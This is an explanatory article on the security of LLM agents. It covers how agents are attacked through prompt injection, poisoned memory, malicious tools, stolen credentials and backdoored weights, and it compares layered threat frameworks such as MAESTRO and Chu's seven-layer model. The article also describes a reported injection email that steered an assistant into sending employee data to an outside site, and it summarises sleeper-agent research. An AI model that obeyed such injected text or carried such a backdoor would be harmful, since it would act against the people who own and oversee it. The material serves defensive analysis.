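# Layered Frameworks for the Security of LLM Agents: Model, Memory, Tools, Orchestration, Credentials and Human Approval

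## How an LLM agent works and what an attacker can reach

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM), a system that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, joined to a program that runs it in a loop. The program carries out the actions specified in the model's output and returns the results to the model. Companies sell such agents to write software, search the web and sort email. The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent more briefly as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) found that some authors call any component that takes a prompt and returns a response an agent, while others require tools, planning or some control over what happens next. The loop matters most for security because it turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results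 back as more text.

Security researchers often divide LLM agents into layers, which they analyse separately because each trusts different inputs or needs different defences. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, counts seven layers, and other schemes divide the same machinery differently.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own can only produce text. When an agent sends an email, the model writes a request in an agreed format that names an email tool and gives the recipient, subject and body. An ordinary program around the model reads the request and sends the email.

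At the start of each round of the loop, the program assembles the context window, which is all the text the model reads at that step: its instructions, the conversation so far, notes from memory, descriptions of the available tools and any results those tools have already returned. The model then generates either a reply or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs that tool, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again.

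OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes the same cycle as an exchange of messages. Each message is labelled with its source, such as developer, user or tool. The model calls a tool by addressing a message to it, and the cycle repeats until the model marks a message as the end of its turn. Builders often add other limits, such as a maximum number of rounds or a pause for human feedback, both of which appear in Anthropic guidance that Willison quoted.

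The program, never the model, sets the source label, so the program can identify with certainty which text came from a tool. The model receives the label only as part of its input, and is trained to take it into account.

### An office assistant at work

In a hypothetical example, a small firm sets up an assistant for its office manager. She is its owner in the sense that it works on her behalf. The assistant reads the office's shared mailbox, keeps notes between sessions, and can call a calendar tool and a payment tool. It delegates research to a second agent. It holds an access token for the firm's accounts and asks its owner before paying anyone. One Monday, she types a request to check and pay the caterer's invoice for Thursday's training day and put the delivery in the calendar.

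The request goes to a model whose weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine its responses, stay the same while the assistant runs. The program places the system prompt before the request. This is a set of standing instructions in which the firm's developer describes what the assistant is for and requires it to ask before paying. The program also searches the assistant's memory. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) distinguishes short-term memory, which tracks the current task, from long-term memory, which persists between sessions. Here, long-term memory contains a note from last month that the caterer charges 14 euros a head, and the program copies that note into the context window.

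The window also contains a tool description for each tool, which tells the model what the tool does and how to call it. The model requests a mailbox search, and the program runs it and returns the tool output, an email with an invoice for 30 lunches. The invoice gives an account number and a price of 420 euros, which matches the note.

The assistant reaches the calendar and payment tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The programs that offer those tools are called MCP servers. Anthropic introduced the standard in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Model Context Protocol (2026), the maintainers' announcement of the current version, reports that by July 2026 developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month. The preceding specification, Model Context Protocol (2025),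 cautions that tools "represent arbitrary code execution", which means that an agent runs someone else's program when it calls a tool.

Before paying, the model requests a check that the caterer is a real company. Orchestration, the logic that decides which model, tool or agent acts next and passes data between them, sends the request to the second agent, which has its own context window and loop. That agent receives a short written task, searches the web and returns a paragraph confirming the company's name and address. Messages between agents are text too. Weber found the same arrangement, a loop that delegates to subagents, in the coding agents of four major providers.

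The model now requests the payment. The program stops and shows the owner the payee, the account number and the amount, and she approves. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, a server can also ask for this kind of confirmation in its answer to a call, and the agent's side then repeats the call with the user's answer attached. The program sends the payment request with the access token only after the owner approves. The token is a credential, meaning a password, key or token that lets the agent act on another system. The surrounding program holds the token, so the model need not see it. The payment service receives a valid request from the firm and cannot determine whether a person or a model composed it.

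In the last rounds, the model books Thursday's delivery in the calendar, saves a note with the caterer's account number and reports that the job is done.

### Why text can hijack an agent

That episode involved no attack, but by its end the context window held text from the firm's developer, the owner, the tool suppliers, the caterer and, through the second agent, several web pages. It also held the assistant's own earlier notes. The model had to treat some of this text as instructions and the rest as facts, but nothing in the way it processes text enforces that distinction.

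In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explained the difficulty by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. For years attackers typed database commands into web forms, and careless websites ran them. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the input can never run as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the preceding text, whoever wrote it.

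Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text to the model. For example, a colleague might open the office assistant's chat window and try to argue it out of its approval rule. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in content that the agent reads while working for someone else. A stranger might email the shared mailbox an invoice with a paragraph asking AI assistants to redirect the caterer's future payments. The stranger needs only the firm's email address, not an account with the firm. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* points out that early AI systems were conversations between one user and one AI, whereas today's products bring in content from many sources.

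OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an attack email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It posed as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring, claimed that the reader's assistant had full authorisation to handle employee profiles, and told the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to an outside site. When a tester asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process, the attack worked half the time. The email reads like office correspondence, and OpenAI concludes that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people, more than crude commands. Filters that classify incoming text usually miss these attacks, because detecting them means recognising a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

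In security, a "confused deputy" is a privileged component that someone without its privileges induces to act on their behalf. Engineers can usually repair one, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so they should design systems to limit what the model can do when an attack succeeds.

### How often attacks succeed

The one-in-two result in OpenAI's test is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal as the study defines it. The rate depends heavily on the setting and on how many attempts the attacker gets. VentureBeat reported both effects for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic documented in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. In a system that operates a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had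 reached 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

The single-attempt and 200-attempt success rates are not interchangeable. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.822¹⁰, or about 86 percent. The measured rate was still below that after 200 attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. An average hides the weak scenarios, which an attacker is free to look for. Raw counts of successful attacks can also mislead, because a higher count may include repeats of the same attack, as *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reported.

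Protections around the model also change the result. In a browser test that gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4 percent with improved safeguards. Newer models do better. The Decoder reported in July 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, it reported a success rate of 2.0 percent after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. This large improvement weakens any argument that every agent is easy to attack. But the model still has no separate channel for data, and an attacker who can send unlimited emails to the office mailbox can make more than 15 attempts.

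### Who is supposed to be in charge

Part of that resistance comes from training models to rank the sources of their instructions. Chu gives the usual order as developer, operator, user and environment. The developer makes the agent, the operator decides which tools to connect, and the environment is all outside content. Companies use these titles differently, and OpenAI's "developer" is the customer who builds an application on its models. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then the developer's, then the user's. It gives no authority to tool outputs, quoted text or the model's own earlier messages.

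In its published guidance for its Claude models, Anthropic ranks itself first, then operators, then users, but the order is not strict because users are entitled to some things that operators cannot take away. The model should treat instructions inside emails, documents and search results as information to weigh, along with anything a subagent returns to it. For the office assistant, the developer's rules generally take priority over the owner's requests, and the assistant should not treat instructions in the caterer's email or the second agent's report as orders.

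In practice, it is harder to keep instructions separate from outside content, because the assistant must act on that content to do its job. To pay the invoice as its owner asked, it has to use the account number on the invoice. OpenAI allows a higher-ranking instruction to give authority to lower-ranking text. Its example of the danger is a user who tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on a company wiki that an attacker has altered. The model should question the suspicious steps before carrying them out, but whether it does depends on its training, unless the surrounding program enforces the ranking separately.

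Chu calls the failure "principal trust inversion", in which the agent treats the least trusted source as authoritative, and traces every surveyed attack on the tool layer to it. That is a broad claim, given that a single author classified the literature, but it fits the email in OpenAI's test, which succeeded by asserting an authorisation that its sender had no right to give.

### Attack surface and trust boundaries

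An agent's attack surface is every point where an attacker can supply input to the agent or otherwise act on it. For the office assistant, the most exposed point is the mailbox, which accepts text from anyone. Next are web pages, which reach the assistant through the second agent. Tool descriptions, MCP servers, stored notes and the access token are harder to reach but are also part of the surface. So is the owner, who can approve a payment without reading it properly.

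A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted source to a part of the system that will act on them. The caterer's email crosses one when it enters the context window. The model's payment request crosses another when the program receives it. A well-built program checks the request at that point, because a stranger may have influenced what the model wrote.

OpenAI's security team looks for attacks by pairing a source (a way to influence the system) with a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). Lecture slides from UT Austin use the same pairing and put the trust boundary between the two, in the context where the agent sees both trusted instructions and untrusted data. If the office assistant could read the mailbox but had no tools for paying, sending or saving anything, a malicious email could do little beyond spoiling a summary. A stranger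 would also have trouble influencing an assistant that could pay but read only what its owner typed. The risk arises because the firm wants the assistant to both read the mailbox and make payments.

### What an attacker gains over a chatbot

Someone who fools a plain chatbot gets a bad answer on a screen, but someone who fools an agent can also exploit its memory, tools and credentials. A false note in the agent's memory may resurface weeks later in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with, as David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at Conscia, told IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, although so far researchers have demonstrated this more often than criminals have used it. Through the agent's tools, an attacker can make payments, send emails and delete files, and some of these actions can't be undone. A fraudulent payment would go out under the firm's own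 token. Attackers only have to convince the agent to use permissions it already has, Moshe Siman Tov Bustan of the security vendor Ox Security said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*.

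## How the main frameworks divide an agent into layers

Published frameworks divide agents into three to ten layers. The number varies because some authors make finer divisions than others, and because they use the word "layer" differently. It can mean a level of a technical stack, a region with its own trust boundary, or a software component.

### Three meanings of "layer"

In a technical stack, each level depends on the one below it. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes roughly this kind of stack for companies that rent out access to their models. Its five layers start with the training data and the weights, continue through the software that serves many customers on shared hardware, and end with the answers and actions that reach users. An attacker who controls a low level can usually affect everything above it. For example, someone who took over the server running the office assistant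 could switch off the approval rule without sending the model any text.

A trust region is a part of the system that accepts a particular kind of input without checking it. The assistant's saved notes form one such region, because the program copies them into the context window without checking that they are correct. The order of the regions matters little here, because the notes neither run on the calendar tool nor support it.

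A component is a piece of software that a firm could list in an inventory. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), which deals with agents in regulated finance, describes modern agents as three "interoperating layers": MCP, messaging between agents, and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches relevant documents and adds them to the context window. All three are components. Components are easy to find, but one component can span several trust regions. For example, the MCP server behind the payment tool supplies a tool description before any call and a tool output after it, and the assistant relies on each for a different purpose.

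Where the assistant's access token belongs depends on what "layer" means. A stack diagram places the token in the infrastructure where the program keeps it. An inventory lists it as an entry in a password store. On a map of trust, it matters most at the payment service, which accepts any request that carries it.

### MAESTRO's seven layers

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, released the first version of MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) in February 2025. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, presented it as a method of threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong with a system before deciding how to defend it. Huang, who co-chairs the Alliance's AI safety working groups, argued that older methods such as STRIDE do little to address attacks on machine learning or interactions between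 agents.

The seven layers, from the bottom, are:

1. Foundation models: the model itself. An attacker might plant a hidden trigger during training or craft inputs that cause errors.
2. Data operations: databases, document stores and the pipelines that retrieve text for the model. An attacker might steal this data or tamper with it.
3. Agent frameworks: the toolkits with which developers build agents. A library in the toolkit might contain malicious code.
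4. Deployment and infrastructure: the servers and cloud services on which agents run. An attacker might break into one machine and move from there to others.
5. Evaluation and observability: testing and monitoring. An attacker might feed false data to the monitoring tools to hide an incident.
6. Security and compliance: controls that cut across all the other layers. Huang assumes that agents do some of this work, so the threats include an attacker who takes over a security agent.
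7. Agent ecosystem: the marketplace where agents meet users, businesses and other agents. The threats include impersonation, false ratings and the manipulation of an agent into misusing its tools.

An analyst using MAESTRO assigns each part of a system to a layer, works through that layer's threats, and then looks for attacks that cross from one layer to another. In Huang's example, an attacker exploits a weakness in the infrastructure (layer 4) to reach a running agent and puts malicious data into the agent's data store (layer 2). That data corrupts the next update of the model (layer 1). The analyst rates each threat by likelihood and impact and plans defences against the highest-rated threats first.

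A community playbook for MAESTRO describes each layer as a category of components and concerns, and adds a separate heading for threats that cross layers. This describes the scheme better than Huang's account of a stack in which each layer hides its complexity from those above. A model runs on servers, but the scheme places the servers three layers above the model, and Huang calls layer 6 "vertical" because it touches all the others.

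The larger practical difficulty is that MAESTRO's first version has no rule for deciding which layer a threat belongs to. It lists model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it many times, at layers 1, 2 and 6, and backdoors at layers 1 and 3. It does not list prompt injection at any of the seven layers. Huang mentions prompt injection only in a later passage on design patterns, as a threat to conversational agents that accept a wide range of inputs.

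Researchers who apply the framework therefore have to fill in the rules. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by agents, assigns threats that alter tool metadata to layer 7, 3 or 2, depending on which object the attacker changes. A tampered tool description, for example, goes to layer 7. The paper reserves layer 1 for threats that depend on how the model behaves, such as an attack that works through the model's response to poisoned context. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), which studies agents that write programs to call their MCP tools, also places direct prompt injection at layer 1 and the source of untrusted tool outputs at layer 7. It concludes that once an agent turns tool outputs into running code, the main work of defense moves from filtering inputs at layer 1 to isolating and monitoring the code at layer 4. MAESTRO can thus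 support a specific recommendation, and the two papers' placements are compatible, but an analyst could not have predicted those placements from Huang's lists alone.

### What the second version moved

The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released on 22 June, expands the framework from seven layers to ten. It groups them into three domains that match the Alliance's reference architecture for agents, published the same day in *AI Agents* (2026). Layers 1 to 3 cover infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge, layers 4 to 7 cover agency, environment and execution, and layers 8 to 10 cover governance and accountability.

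The Alliance's public summaries describe the ten layers by domain rather than individually, but they still show several changes. Infrastructure has moved from fourth place into the bottom domain, so the order is closer to that of a real stack. Governance now takes up the top three layers, whereas compliance previously shared a single layer below the agent ecosystem. Identity management has gained the most prominence. In the first version, attacks on an agent's identity were one of thirteen threats listed under the agent ecosystem. In the second, identity belongs to a group of cross-cutting layers, along with governance, safety and monitoring. Since there are four of these functions and only three governance layers, at least two functions must share a layer or one must sit elsewhere.

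The Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) uses the reference architecture to describe an agent's structure and MAESTRO to identify its risks, two jobs that Huang's 2025 post did together. The "control plane" is the means by which an owner directs and supervises agents. The Alliance's *Securing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) states that it is "not a single product, layer, or service" and spreads it across all ten layers. In the office assistant, the approval screen, the limits on the access token and the activity log would all belong to the control plane, whichever layers they sit in.

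An agent does not divide naturally into ten parts. *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework* (Huang, 2026), published in the same month, sets out a design method with nine "pillars" and pairs it with MAESTRO for threat modelling.

### Chu's seven layers and the test behind them

Chu's Layered Attack Surface Model, from April 2026, also has seven layers, but it starts from trust. Chu takes as a precedent the OSI model, the standard division of computer networking into seven levels, which made the trust boundaries and security duties of each level explicit. For an agent, the corresponding step is to identify what the system takes for granted at each layer:

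1. Foundation: the model's weights and its safety training are sound.
2. Cognitive: the agent's own chain of reasoning is correct.
3. Memory: whatever a search of memory returns is reliable.
4. Tool execution: tool outputs report the facts.
5. Coordination: a message from another agent deserves the trust that its sender's role or rank suggests.
6. Ecosystem: the installed tools, packages and models are harmless.
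7. Governance: the logs faithfully reflect what the agent intended.

The office assistant relied on several of these assumptions to pay one invoice. It took last month's price from memory (layer 3) and the account number from an email that a tool returned (layer 4), and it accepted the second agent's report that the caterer existed (layer 5). It also used calendar and payment servers that other people had written (layer 6).

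Chu then adds a test, missing from MAESTRO's first version, for when two attack surfaces are distinct layers. First, their trust boundaries must be independent, meaning that an attack exploiting one boundary goes undetected at the other without extra monitoring there. Second, they must require different defences, meaning that controls that work at one cannot, for structural reasons, be applied at the other.

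Chu's example compares memory with tools. Many memory systems convert each stored text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and search by comparing these lists. An attacker might craft an entry whose embedding makes it appear in searches where it doesn't belong. A program that checks the format of tool outputs doesn't examine embeddings, nor does a check on embeddings examine tool outputs. In Chu's notation, *Rᵢ* is the form in which attacks on layer *i* appear, and the forms for different layers may not overlap, so *Rᵢ* ∩ *Rⱼ* = ∅ whenever *i* ≠ *j*. Chu offers a proof about the limits of defences that depends on this condition.

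The test separates even the foundation and cognitive layers, which share a single neural network. One known attack on a model's weights uses a computed string of characters that reliably triggers bad behaviour. A checker that reads only the agent's planned actions can't detect that string. A false premise in the agent's reasoning looks like ordinary language, so training the model to resist strange strings does nothing to stop it. Chu therefore presents the layered model as a way to decide where controls should go, and doesn't require each layer to be a separate component.

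Plain text makes it hard to meet the condition that forms never overlap. Suppose the office assistant reads a malicious email and saves one sentence of it as a note. That sentence was a tool output, is now a memory entry, and will become part of what the model reasons from when the program next loads it. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions could examine the sentence at any of these points, so at least one control works at both the memory layer and the tool layer. Chu's example avoids this overlap because it compares lists of numbers with structured records, whereas most of what the office assistant reads is prose. The governance layer fits the condition least well, because Chu defines it by failures of accountability that can follow an attack on any of the other six layers.

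Despite these objections, a firm can still use the seven assumptions as a checklist of what its agent trusts without verification, and few other schemes offer one. The objections do suggest that the boundaries are a matter of degree.

### Smaller schemes from work on OpenClaw

Several 2026 papers use far fewer layers and test them on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and connect to their messaging apps. Peter Steinberger launched it in late 2025 under another name. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 200,000 people had starred the project on the code-sharing site GitHub by late February 2026.

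*Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) divides an agent into four layers, in the order an attack moves through them. Hostile text enters through the context and instruction layer and becomes an action in the tool and action layer. The attack may then outlast the session in the state and persistence layer and spread through the ecosystem and automation layer, which covers skills, plugins and outside services. For example, a malicious invoice emailed to the office assistant could cause it to make a payment and save the account number, and the attack could then spread to the firm's other systems.

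The order makes the scheme easy to remember and draws attention to what happens after the first mistake. But it describes one common path, and some attacks don't follow it. A malicious skill starts in the fourth layer, and a thief who wants a single payment doesn't need the last two. Ordering by stages also changes where familiar attacks belong. Xu and Chen put a malicious tool output in the context layer because it becomes part of what the model reads, while Chu puts it in the tool layer because the error is trusting the tool.

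Ying and colleagues use three layers, which they also call "orthogonal dimensions". The first, AI and cognitive security, covers prompt injection and corrupted memory. The second, software and execution security, covers tools, skills and the isolation of running programs. The third, information and system security, covers logins and stored secrets. These are close to three specialities within a security team, which could make it easy to decide who should fix a given problem. But Ying and colleagues assign each flaw to a single layer, so the layers are not strictly orthogonal dimensions, which are independent scales on which every attack has a position. Their defence plan also uses "layers" in a different sense, to mean four successive stages at which a program can intercept an attack.

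Their broad cognitive category can include failures without an attacker. In one widely reported incident, OpenClaw deleted a user's entire inbox. The emails had filled the context window, and when the program compressed the older text to make space, it lost the user's instruction not to delete anything. Nobody had sent the agent anything false, so a framework built on misplaced trust is less useful here than one organized around what can go wrong with the model's context.

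*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) sorts threats by origin rather than location: flaws inside the agent, attacks from outside, and problems that arise as the agent interacts with tools or other agents. A developer can use this scheme to explain why a failure happened, but would still need to work out which part of the system to change.

### Where the same six things end up

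The table compares where the frameworks place six parts of an agent. For MAESTRO's second version, "probably" marks a placement inferred from the names of its domains.

| Part of the agent | MAESTRO, first version (Huang) | MAESTRO, second version (Cloud Security Alliance) | Layered Attack Surface Model (Chu) | Four layers (Xu and Chen) | Three layers (Ying and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
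| Prompt | No layer of its own; later users place prompt injection at layer 1 | Unclear | System prompt in Cognitive; injection by a user in Tool execution | Context and instruction | AI and cognitive |
| Memory | Data operations, with all other data | Probably layers 1–3 | Memory | State and persistence | AI and cognitive; unencrypted storage in Information and system |
| Tools | Misuse in Agent ecosystem | Probably layers 4–7 | Tool execution when running; Ecosystem when installed | Tool and action; skills in Ecosystem and automation | Software and execution |
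| Messages between agents | Impersonation in Agent ecosystem | Unclear | Coordination | No layer of its own | No layer of its own |
| Credentials | Identity attacks in Agent ecosystem | Cross-cutting, under identity management | No layer of its own | No layer of its own; identity settings in State and persistence | Information and system |
| Human approval | A design pattern, outside the layers | Probably layers 8–10 | A defence within Tool execution | No layer of its own | No layer of its own |

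MAESTRO's first version has no memory layer, so the office assistant's notes would fall under data operations. The data poisoning entry there concerns training data. A small firm that rents its model has no training data, so an analyst working down the list could tick off that entry without asking who can write to the notes. The entries on data tampering and compromised retrieval would cover the problem, but only if the analyst already thinks of the notes as data worth attacking.

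Chu's model has a layer for memory but none for credentials. Chu lists privilege escalation, in which an attacker gains powers beyond those granted, as a threat to tools, and authentication between agents as a defence for coordination. Neither quite covers a thief who copies the office assistant's token and uses it from another computer, because the agent has read nothing false and called no tool. Ying and colleagues describe a flaw of this kind in OpenClaw, where one click on a malicious link made the victim's browser send an authentication token to the attacker.

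By Chu's test, credentials look like a separate layer. A filter on tool outputs would not detect the copied token, and cancelling the token would stop the thief but would not correct a false note in memory. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* cites work that treats authentication and delegated authority as a separate frontier, and the Alliance's promotion of identity management also supports treating credentials separately. On credentials, the second version of MAESTRO and the three-layer scheme both do better than Chu's more careful model.

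Human approval is the part that most often lacks its own layer. Huang discusses people in the loop only as a design pattern, where the threat is an attacker who manipulates human feedback so that the agent learns bad habits. That is a different problem from an owner who approves a payment without reading it. Chu treats human confirmation as one of several defences for tools, which is partly reasonable, since approval exists to stop bad actions. But attackers can also target the approver. If a fraudster registers a company whose name differs from the caterer's by one letter, the approval screen may show accurate details and still mislead the owner. No filter on tool outputs would fix that, and a clearer screen would not protect anything else, so approval arguably passes Chu's test too.

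Outside security, at least one design treats human oversight as a layer. *The Agentic Enterprise Capability Framework*, a five-layer plan for running agents across a company, includes a "Human Governance Interface" and a layer for persistent context. It also says that the technical layers cannot mature independently of the company's ability to govern them.

### The instruction file

Many agents load a file of standing instructions at the start of every session. OpenClaw, for example, assembles its system prompt partly from files in the agent's workspace. Suppose the office assistant has such a file. The firm's developer downloaded a template from a public collection and added the firm's rules, and the assistant may add lines as it learns its owner's preferences. One morning, the file contains a line with a false account number for the caterer.

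This could be a prompt problem, because the program places the line among the assistant's standing instructions. It could equally be a memory problem, because the line persists between sessions and the assistant may have written it. If the line came with the template, it is a supply-chain problem, meaning the harm came in something the firm obtained from someone else.

Xu and Chen's definitions support all three readings. They put startup files under context and instruction, workspace files under state and persistence, and skills, which also bring in outside instructions, under ecosystem and automation. In MAESTRO's first version, the file could count as stored data in layer 2 or as part of the agent's framework in layer 3. Under the rule in *Beyond the Mandate*, an attack that works through the model's response to the file would belong to layer 1.

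Chu's closest example leads to yet another answer. A flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, allowed a project file to trigger an attacker's code. Chu assigns this case to the tool layer and prescribes isolating tool outputs. An MCP server that secretly copied users' emails to an outsider falls in Chu's ecosystem layer, where the remedy is to verify software against a list of approved parts. An instruction file from a public template resembles both cases. When classifying research papers that could belong to more than one layer, Chu chose the lower one. This rule keeps counts consistent but doesn't help a developer choose which defence to build.

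Chu's test is more useful when applied to the routes by which the false line could have entered the file. If an attacker altered the template before the developer downloaded it, comparing it with a trusted copy could reveal the change, but a record of the assistant's own edits would not. If a malicious email later induced the assistant to add the line, the file would have passed the comparison at installation, and the evidence would be in the record of edits. Because different checks detect them, the two routes belong to different layers, even though both put the same line in the same file.

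The routes meet at the prompt, because the line does harm only when the model reads it. A control there, such as requiring the owner to approve any changed account number, could work however the line got in. The earlier controls take less of her time. Denying the assistant permission to edit the file closes the memory route, and checking the template before installation narrows the supply-chain route. Neither helps if the developer typed the wrong account number, because the program would then be loading a genuine, unaltered file.

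## The model and the prompt

How a model responds to a false account number in its instruction file depends on the text in its context window and on its weights, and an attacker can change either. An email to the office mailbox may be enough to change the text. Tampering with the weights usually requires access to the model before the firm starts using it, but can stay hidden for much longer.

### Attacks on the weights

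A model's weights come from training, so anyone who controls part of the training data can influence them. The usual aim is a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with the harmful response and leaves the other examples alone, so the model looks normal to a tester who doesn't know the trigger.

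The best-known evidence that Chu surveys comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who trained language models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared, such as a particular year in the current date. Later safety training did not remove the behaviour. Another attack, Sleeper Cell, targets agents. Its trigger is the formal definition of a particular tool, so testing the model without tools will never set it off.

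Suppose the office firm's developer replaced its rented model with a free one that a stranger had fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of examples) for bookkeeping. If the stranger had planted a backdoor, the assistant might handle hundreds of invoices correctly and then request payment to the wrong account when one supplier's name appeared. The firm would find no malicious email in its mailbox, because the backdoor would be in the model.

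Detecting a backdoor is hard because almost anything can serve as a trigger. Chu reports that one detector, which looks for shifts in the meaning of a model's answers, reached 92.5 percent accuracy on known examples, but this is weak evidence that it would catch new kinds of backdoor. Chu also recommends that developers accept only weights whose origin they can verify and monitor the agent's behaviour over long periods. A firm that rents its model has to rely on the supplier to verify the weights' origin.

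### One network, two layers

Chu separates the foundation layer (the weights) from the cognitive layer (the agent's live reasoning), although they share one network, because a check suited to one can't detect an attack on the other. This is right for the clearest cases. Inspecting the caterer's email would not reveal a backdoor in the weights, and comparing the weights with a trusted copy would not reveal a malicious email.

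The boundary is harder to find in Chu's other examples. Chu counts an adversarial suffix, a computed string of characters, as an attack on the weights, but the suffix leaves the weights unchanged and reaches the model as text, so a program can look for it. Chu defines the foundation layer's contents as products of training, yet gives a text filter as an example of a control for that layer. If the layer includes all the text a model reads, it also includes the false premises that Chu assigns to the cognitive layer. Backdoored models cause the reverse problem, because Chu lists them as a cognitive threat in the summary of the layers but calls them foundation-layer attacks in the discussion.

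A simpler rule is to classify each attack by what the attacker changed. A backdoor then belongs with the model, even though text triggers it, and an adversarial suffix belongs with the prompt, even though the attacker needed some model's weights to compute it. This also groups attacks by who can defend against them, since only the people who train or distribute a model can keep backdoors out of it, while whoever runs the agent can check each new piece of text.

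This rule separates attacks better than it separates defences. Chu treats two layers as distinct only if controls for one structurally can't apply at the other, yet training, which changes only the weights, is a main defence against malicious text. Chu accepts that safety training shifts a model's typical responses, but argues that it can't target particular patterns in the context window. Experiments must determine how much training helps, which depends partly on where the text arrives.

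### The same words in different places

In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) wrote 98 attack cases and tested them on 10 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each case combined a harmful action with a false reason for it, such as sending an email to a different address because the mail system would otherwise crash. The two versions of each case differed only in whether this text appeared in the user's message or in material from a tool. That material was a tool's description in 50 cases and a tool's output in 24. In the remaining 24, one tool's description contained an instruction about using another tool.

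The simplest measure, the Safety Asymmetry Score (SAS), subtracts one attack success rate (ASR) from the other:

SAS = ASR(tool) − ASR(chat)

This comparison is flawed because it mixes the effect of the text's location with the effect of being able to act. In the chat version, the model had no tools, so it could only write a reply agreeing to send an email, and a second model judged whether that reply counted as a success.

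To separate the two, Syed and Yasaei added a control. The malicious text stayed in the user's message, but the model had the same tools as in the tool version, and the same automatic check of its tool calls decided whether the attack had succeeded. Their main measure uses this control, written chat+T:

SAS(trust) = ASR(tool) − ASR(chat+T)

A score below zero means that the text worked less often when it came from a tool than when it came from the user. GLM 4.6, from Z.ai, scored 37.1 − 35.4 = +1.7 percentage points, so the location made almost no difference. DeepSeek V3 scored 45.6 − 75.9 = −30.3. With the text in the user's message, attacks on DeepSeek V3 succeeded 75.9 percent of the time when it had tools and 35.0 percent when it didn't. Without the control, its score would therefore have been about +11 (45.6 − 35.0), which would have wrongly suggested that the text worked more often when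 it came from a tool.

Five of the models were agent-trained, meaning their makers advertise tool or agent use as a main aim of training. Their trust scores averaged −11.6 points, 24.2 points higher than the −35.8 average of the five general models. The gap remained in a statistical model that allowed for differences between individual models and cases, and model size did not explain it. Syed and Yasaei conclude that general models discount instructions from tools heavily, and much more than agent-trained models do.

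The underlying success rates, which cover all three kinds of case, suggest a more limited conclusion.

| Location of the malicious text | Agent-trained models | General models |
|---|---|---|
| User's message, no tools available | 24.3% | 54.0% |
| User's message, tools available | 52.5% | 77.7% |
| System prompt | 49.7% | 56.5% |
| Tool description or output | 40.9% | 41.9% |

Attacks through tools succeeded about equally often against the agent-trained and general models. Nearly all of the 24.2-point gap comes from the user's message, where the agent-trained models complied less often, so the gap doesn't show that agent training makes a model easier to attack through its tools. Some agent-trained models also don't fit the pattern. GLM 4.5 Air scored −26.5, level with the highest-scoring general model, and Qwen3 Next 80B scored −42.2, below four of the five general models. Three models from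 two companies account for the group's higher average.

A negative score isn't a fault in itself, because users, unlike outside text, are entitled to give instructions. The score also doesn't measure safety, since Qwen3 235B and GLM 4.5 Air both scored −26.5, but attacks through tools succeeded 59.2 percent of the time against the first and 34.7 percent against the second.

Attacks in tool descriptions succeeded more often than attacks in tool outputs against nine of the ten models. The success rates were 53.3 and 6.7 percent respectively for agent-trained models, and 46.0 and 16.7 percent for general models. Syed and Yasaei infer that models treat descriptions as instructions and outputs as data, which is plausible because a model has to follow a tool's description to use the tool properly.

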